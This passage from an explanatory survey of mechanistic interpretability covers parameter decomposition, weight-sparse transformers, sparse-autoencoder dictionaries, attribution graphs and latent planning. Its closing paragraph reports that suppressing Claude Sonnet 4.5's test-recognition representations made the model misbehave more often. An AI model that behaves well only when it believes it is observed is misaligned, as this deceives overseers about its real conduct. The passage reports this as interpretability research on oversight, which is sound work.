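VPD can also split attention layers, whereas attribution graphs usually hold attention patterns fixed. In one layer, a pair of components makes tokens attend to the text just before them. Removing one of these components greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Both have substantial weights in several of the layer's six heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, so a researcher who studied one head at a time would see only part of the mechanism.

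Because the components are parts of the weights, changing one edits the model directly. The researchers found a component that was important for completing emoticons such as ":)". They added the output direction for the letter "o" to the component's writing direction, and the model began to complete emoticons with "o" instead. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. With ten examples, fine-tuning disturbed the surrounding text less than the edit did but disturbed other text more. The researchers had chosen a task that seemed to depend on very few components, so the experiment shows that such edits are possible, but not that they usually work this well.

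### Removals that break the model

VPD does not fully meet its own requirement, because removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant components greatly changes the model's output. In the final test, the opponent could alter only the parts of the model that VPD had marked as unimportant, and had to use the same removals for every text in a batch. The KL divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, and 40.2 after 320, when the outputs were almost completely different.

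This threatens the main goal of dividing up the weights, which was to find explanations that hold across inputs. Suppose one text needs components 1 to 200 and another needs components 201 to 400. A model with all 400 should handle both texts, but only if each set is harmless on the other. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether their decomposition is robust enough for this. They also don't want complete robustness, because an opponent can always combine many tiny effects into a large one, as in the example with 1,000 components. They suggest requiring only that the model withstand removals someone might realistically make.

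Another difficulty is that components for individual features may not add up to the original weights. Olah and colleagues consider two features that share one neuron as f_1 − f_2, when the next layer has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features. If each feature had its own component with a weight of 2, the components would add up to 4 instead of 2. The shared weight could be treated as one component, but that component would serve both features, so the weights would not be divided up by feature. Olah and colleagues note that other arrangements share weights only partly, which makes a single component a less natural description.

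It is also unclear whether VPD works on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a rival method based on activations, reports that VPD's components in larger models are uninterpretable and work poorly for model editing.

### Networks trained to come apart

If a finished network is hard to divide, researchers can instead train one whose parts are separate from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which the vast majority of weights are exactly zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so researchers have far fewer paths to trace and can study the computation directly, without a dictionary of features.

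For a set of simple tasks, the researchers pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average than those in dense models with a similar loss on general text. The circuits were also necessary, since performance on a task collapsed when the researchers removed only its circuit.

Finding a small circuit for one task does not show that its weights play the same role in other tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests weights one at a time in a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and, for further comparison, the dense Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an interpretable role, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. Since the zero weights need no explanation,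 this accounts for a large share of all the parameters in the sparse models.

Forcing most weights to zero leaves a model of a given size with far fewer nonzero weights to learn with, and the sparse models retain only some of the ability to model language. The comparison of circuit sizes does not show this drop in capability because it compared sparse and dense models with the same loss. A sparse model needs more neurons or more training to reach the same loss as a dense one.

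Sparse training also produces a new model and leaves existing ones unexplained. The OpenAI researchers therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that convert the activations of each into those of the other. They trained for good predictions even when text passed through a mixture of sparse and dense layers. An explanation of a sparse layer might then carry over to the dense layer it can replace, but good predictions do not show that the two layers compute in the same way.

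## How much of a large model can be attributed to features?

Researchers have so far split the weights of only fairly small models, but they have trained dictionaries of latents on models in commercial use. Most evidence about how much of a large model researchers can explain therefore comes from dictionaries.

### From one layer to every layer

The best-known large dictionaries date from 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. That year, Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Producing the collection took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations filled more than 20 petabytes.

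Newer collections have smaller dictionaries but cover every layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes one for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, as well as transcoders for the MLP. Most of these have 16,000 or 256,000 latents, but four layers of each model also have residual-stream dictionaries with a million. Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters to produce the collection. That is over 20 times the five models' combined parameter count, although the collection includes many dictionaries for the same layer with different sizes and settings.

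In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Qwen's developers released autoencoders for every layer of seven models. The 27-billion-parameter model has 64 layers with about 80,000 latents each, or roughly 5 million in total. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million working latents, all for a single layer.

Following features across layers takes more compute and more parameters. McDougall and colleagues used specialised code to make the compute for cross-layer transcoders grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers. They trained these transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

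### Why the number of latents is not a count of features

Researchers choose the number of latents before training. For five of its seven models, *Qwen-Scope* sets it at 16 times the number of dimensions in the layer. The other two models each have one dictionary at 16 times and another at 64 times, so the same layer has 32,000 latents in one dictionary and 128,000 in the other.

Dead latents inflate the number further. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many working ones. Almost all the Qwen dictionaries have a negligible number of dead latents, though they are much smaller.

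Even the number of working latents is not a reliable count of a model's features. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest Claude dictionary corresponds to two latents in the next and eleven in the largest. The eleven are more specific, but the model was the same each time, so its knowledge of San Francisco had not grown. Larger dictionaries also contain some latents with no counterpart in the smaller ones, such as a group for earthquakes. The number of latents can therefore increase because a dictionary finds new features, divides old ones more finely, or both.

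The theory of superposition doesn't provide the missing count either. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that researchers have called capacity. They also report Adler and Shavit's result that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute all the tasks in a family than a layer needs just to store their results. An upper limit on how many features a layer could store may therefore be well above the number the network can compute with.

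### Which concepts have a latent

One can choose a list of concepts the model can recall and check how many have their own latent, instead of counting features. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet short texts that ended with the name of a concept, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had the model describe each one. A person then judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough and many streets in some of them, but only about 60% of the boroughs had their own latent in the largest dictionary.

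Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it appeared in text. The researchers tested 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept was more likely than not to have a latent once its frequency reached roughly one in N, where N is the number of working latents in the dictionary. For the largest dictionary, this is about one occurrence in 12 million words.

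By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents, more than 80 times as many as the largest one has. If the autoencoder also needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, the training data must grow by the same factor. Compute grows with the product of dictionary size and training data, so a single layer would take more than 6,000 times as much. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They expected finding the rest, in every layer, to take much more compute than training the model had.

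This estimate assumes that every concept needs its own latent, which may not be true. A latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. If the model represents the concept that way, a dictionary without a New York City latent has missed nothing. The borough test cannot distinguish this case from a real gap, so it shows that the list of named latents is incomplete but not how much information is missing.

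Gaps in a dictionary still matter to anyone who needs a particular latent. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that a dictionary is not guaranteed to contain the concept someone wants to study. Methods that remove unwanted concepts from image generators by suppressing their latents therefore can't remove a concept that has no latent.

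### The part of the activation that is left over

Reconstruction error measures what a dictionary misses without requiring a list of concepts. The Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Since variance is a squared quantity, the typical error could be up to √0.35 ≈ 0.59 times the activation's typical distance from its average, which is substantial for a reconstruction made from nearly 300 latents.

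Some of the variation in activations that the features don't explain may be irrelevant to the model. Braun and colleagues, for example, found a direction in GPT-2 along which activations varied greatly with little effect on the output. But when Gao and others replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from their dictionary, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. GPT-4 kept most of its ability to predict text, but the drop was large by the standards of model training, where a tenfold increase in compute is a major investment.

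The damage also depends on which activations the reconstruction replaces. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues found that dictionaries left roughly the same share of variance unexplained in the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, but replacing the residual stream consistently harmed predictions more than replacing either of the other two. This is probably because the residual stream carries the contributions of all earlier layers, whereas a poor reconstruction of one MLP's output leaves the other contributions intact. A percentage of variance explained is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which activations were reconstructed.

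Attribution graphs depend on transcoders, which did worse than autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. *Gemma Scope* (2024) lists several possible explanations, including that transcoders work less well on larger models or with the newer kind of MLP in Gemma 2, and that one of the implementations contained errors. McDougall and colleagues later added a linear shortcut from the transcoder's input to its output, so that latents did not have to reproduce the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. The shortcut reduced the unexplained variance at a given sparsity.

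Much of the autoencoder's error is systematic rather than random noise. In a 2024 study of this "dark matter", Engels and others found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. One possible reason is that some of what the layer represents is active on most inputs, and so fits badly into a code that allows only a few latents at a time. Predicting the error does not explain what it means, however, and McDougall and colleagues still list measuring how much autoencoders miss, and how much this matters, as an open problem.

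### How much of an answer a graph explains

Two common scores measure how much of the influence in an attribution graph passes through interpreted latents. Completeness is the average share of each node's input that comes from interpreted latents, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Replacement is the share of the influence from the prompt to the answer that travels entirely through interpreted latents.

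Replacement is usually lower than the share of input that interpreted latents supply at each step, because a gap at any step excludes the whole path. If interpreted latents supply 83% of the input at every step, a three-step path keeps only 0.83³ ≈ 57% of its influence.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) give both scores for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used Gemma-2-2B and a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million latents. After pruning, the graph still had 1,182 latents.

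| Version of the graph | Latents in groups | Number of groups | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped by people | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Grouped automatically | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The manually grouped version is short enough to read, with groups such as "Texas" and "say Austin". But only 30% of the influence follows the path it describes from beginning to end. The other 70% passes at some point through error nodes or ungrouped latents. The automatic version covers more, but its groups contain 57 latents on average, so it is less clear that the latents in each group all do the same thing. This example is one short factual question in a small model, and researchers keep returning to it because it works well.

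In 2025, Lindsey and others at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and found the results satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This rate reflects their own judgement and depends on which prompts they chose. They also cautioned that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The rate therefore measures how often the method produced a useful explanation, not how much of the model it explained.

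### Attention that the graph does not explain

Even a perfect replacement score would leave the frozen attention patterns unexplained, and for some behaviours, most of the computation lies in determining which positions to attend to.

Autoencoders trained on attention outputs explain only part of how attention works. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries combine the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so a latent can describe what information reached a token but not why the model retrieved it. Templeton and colleagues expect many attention features to be spread over several heads. Parameter decomposition can trace a mechanism across heads, but it remains unproven on large models.

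In the meantime, researchers can at least let attention change when they test a graph, as Birardi and Paulo did when they intervened on their groups of latents. If the model's answer had depended on changes in attention that the graph ignored, many of their interventions should have failed.

### One prompt at a time

Because a latent may play a different role on another prompt, Birardi and Paulo grouped latents by how they behaved on several. For the Dallas question, they had a language model write a few related sentences, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". They then recorded where each latent fired most strongly and applied fixed rules:

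- If a latent fires on the same meaningful word each time, it represents that word.
- If it fires on a family of related words, it represents a broader concept.
- If it fires weakly across the whole sentence, it represents a relation or context.
- If it is in the later half of the network and fires on words such as "is" or "the" just before a particular word, it helps to produce that word.

A single prompt can mislead about what a latent does. One latent helped produce the word "capital", but on the Dallas question it fired on "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. The other sentences made its role clear, because there it also fired on "the" and "as", always just before "capital".

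To test the groups, the researchers used them to change the model's answer. For example, they suppressed the latents for Chicago, Illinois and Springfield and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, then checked whether the model answered "Austin". Across the 49 other starting states, this worked 40 times with the automatic groups and 38 times with the groups made by people. It never worked with the same number of random latents from the same layers. With the most influential latents in the graph, it worked at most six times, even though their total influence was greater than that of the groups. The groups therefore contain information that is missing from the influence scores.

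The researchers developed the rules on state capitals, where the replacement worked for 73% of all pairs of states. Results on other kinds of question varied widely. The replacement worked for 78% of pairs when the question was who wrote the book a fictional character appears in, 42% when it was who founded the company behind a product, and 19% when it was who painted a painting.

Even the successful swaps are weaker evidence than they may appear. The experiment amplified the new latents by a factor of 20 by default, and when this failed, an algorithm searched for a strength that worked. A pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups produced the new answer. The random latents went through the same search, so the comparison is fair. But, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, amplifying latents this strongly reveals little about how much they normally contribute.

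### A substitute may take a different route

Transcoders are trained to match an MLP's output, but they may compute it differently. Suppose an MLP adds two numbers with a general rule, and a transcoder learns a separate latent for each common sum, such as 2 + 3 and 4 + 5. The outputs agree on every common sum, so the error nodes are small and the scores are high. But a graph built from the transcoder would wrongly suggest that the model looks up memorised answers. The mistake would appear only on sums that were rare in the transcoder's training data.

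Completeness and replacement cannot detect this, since they measure how much of the output the latents reproduce. A better test is to predict what the original model will do in a new situation where the two explanations disagree. In the example, one could try an unusual sum, or change the activation for one number and check whether the answer changes by the right amount for any pair of numbers. A penalty on differences in later layers, like the one Braun and colleagues used, keeps the substitute's intermediate results closer to the original's, but the steps between two layers could still differ.

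### When other parts compensate

Ablation can understate what a part of a model does if other parts take over. In GPT-2, Wang and others found attention heads that copy the recipient's name when the model predicts who receives something. When they removed these heads, other heads that had contributed little did much of the copying.

For example, suppose one head adds 3 to the score of the right name, and a backup head adds 2 only if the first is missing. Removing the first head lowers the score by only 1, and removing only the backup head doesn't change it. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although removing both lowers the score by 3. Unlike the two parts in the earlier example of min(1, a + b), which were redundant all along, the backup head changes its behaviour in response to the ablation.

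If the backup head is held at its original value while the first head is removed, the full effect of 3 appears. Comparing the two experiments shows how much the rest of the network compensated. An attribution graph would not show this compensation if it happened through attention patterns, because the graph treats those patterns as fixed.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A faithful circuit may not be the only one. Latents and neurons gave equally small circuits for verb agreement, and alternative circuits also exist within a single set of units. Birardi and Paulo could redirect a model's answer by changing its representation of the city, the state, the capital or a combination of them. Changing all three worked best for only 15% of pairs of states, and the best combination depended mainly on the target state. If the model used a single chain from city to state to capital, one might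 expect the same link to be the best place to intervene every time. The variation is consistent with several partly independent routes to the answer, though the unusual strength of the interventions may also contribute to it.

A circuit is more informative when researchers report which alternatives they tested. Even if 21 latents are sufficient for an answer, a different 21 might be sufficient too. To claim that the first set is *the* circuit, researchers would have to show that the model fails without it and that no other set performs as well, which is rarely feasible with thousands of latents.

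### The labour of labelling

Graphs for short prompts in Gemma-2-2B typically contain 600 to 5,000 latents, and Birardi and Paulo cite a report that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph. Reading the graphs for a thousand prompts would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, and a deployed model encounters far more than a thousand situations.

Automatic grouping removes most of this work and, on the Dallas question, matched people's results. People still have to choose the prompts and decide whether the groups answer the original question. Automation also cannot recover what is in the error nodes, because they contain no latents to label.

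### Planning a word ahead in models of different sizes

Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, examined one ability in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. ("Latent" in this title means unspoken and has nothing to do with dictionaries.)

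They asked whether a model chooses a word in advance and prepares the text for it. They required evidence of two effects:

- The model has an internal representation of a later word, and this representation causes it to write that word.
- The same representation causes it to write a context that suits the word.

A probe that predicts the later word does not meet this standard. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" did not affect the choice of "is".

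English articles provide a simple test of whether a model plans for a word before writing it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the next word will be "accountant". All the models were good at producing "a" where it was correct. Where "an" was correct, the two smallest models still always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" more than 80% of the time. Models in between improved steadily with size. In a similar task with "is" and "are", smaller models often computed the right number without using it to choose the verb, and wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

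The researchers then built attribution graphs with transcoders. They counted a latent as a planning latent if it was active just before the article and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten examples that activated it most strongly. In the 14-billion-parameter model, latents for "accountant" activated other latents that promote "an".

To test this explanation, they switched off the planning latents where a model had succeeded and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Amplifying random latents did not help. Switching off or amplifying the planning latents had little effect where the correct article was "a", probably because the models produce "a" by default.

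Another experiment kept all the other latents at their original values, so that the planning latents could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, and amplification hurt about as often as it helped. The planning latents therefore work largely through the latents that promote an article, which is consistent with the graphs. This is a stronger test than ablation alone because it checks an intermediate step in the explanation.

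The models were less successful at planning over longer distances. When they completed rhyming couplets, the larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often identified the rhyme in advance. But they seldom prepared the words leading up to it, although Lindsey and others had found such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers pushed the Qwen models towards a particular word in ordinary prose, the models did some planning of both kinds, identifying the word in advance and preparing the text before it. The larger models did more of this planning.

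These results show that attribution graphs can explain a specific ability in models with up to 14 billion parameters, and that larger models can have clearer mechanisms for it. They provide little evidence about how much of each model the graphs explain. Even in the cases that worked best, planning latents accounted for only a small part of the influence on the article. The comparison between sizes also depends on separate transcoders for each model. If the transcoders for the smallest models missed their planning latents, those models would appear to plan less than they do, though their answers would still differ from those of the larger models.

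Larger models do not always have clearer parts. Cirillo and colleagues describe an experiment with vision models in which people saw two images and had to say which one strongly activated a particular neuron. They were more accurate for the original models than for larger versions.

### What developers use dictionaries for

Recent work by developers relies less on a complete list of features. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team confirmed that the team had given fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, even as it released its largest collection of them. They say they are more interested in using the tools to investigate strange behaviour, such as invented facts and successful attempts to bypass safeguards, than in designing new autoencoders.

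*Qwen-Scope* describes several uses of latents in model development. In one case, a Qwen3 model began to mix Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The developers ranked the latents by how strongly they fired on the answer, found one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, after which the model answered in English. During training, they also penalized latents associated with the wrong language. To teach a model not to repeat itself endlessly, they amplified latents for repetition. This produced examples of an otherwise rare fault, which the model could then learn to avoid.

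These uses need a few working latents, and the results can be checked by looking at the model's answers. Comparing test sets depends more on coverage. The developers record which latents fire on the last token of each question and treat two tests as similar if they activate mostly the same latents. If a dictionary has no latent for some rare skill, two tests could look alike even though only one requires that skill.

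Safety assessments are harder to check in this way, because they may be looking for something that the model's answers do not reveal. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal representations related to recognising a test. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic used this result alongside many behavioural tests. The experiment could reveal only problems related to the representations that the researchers had found, so it could not rule out others.
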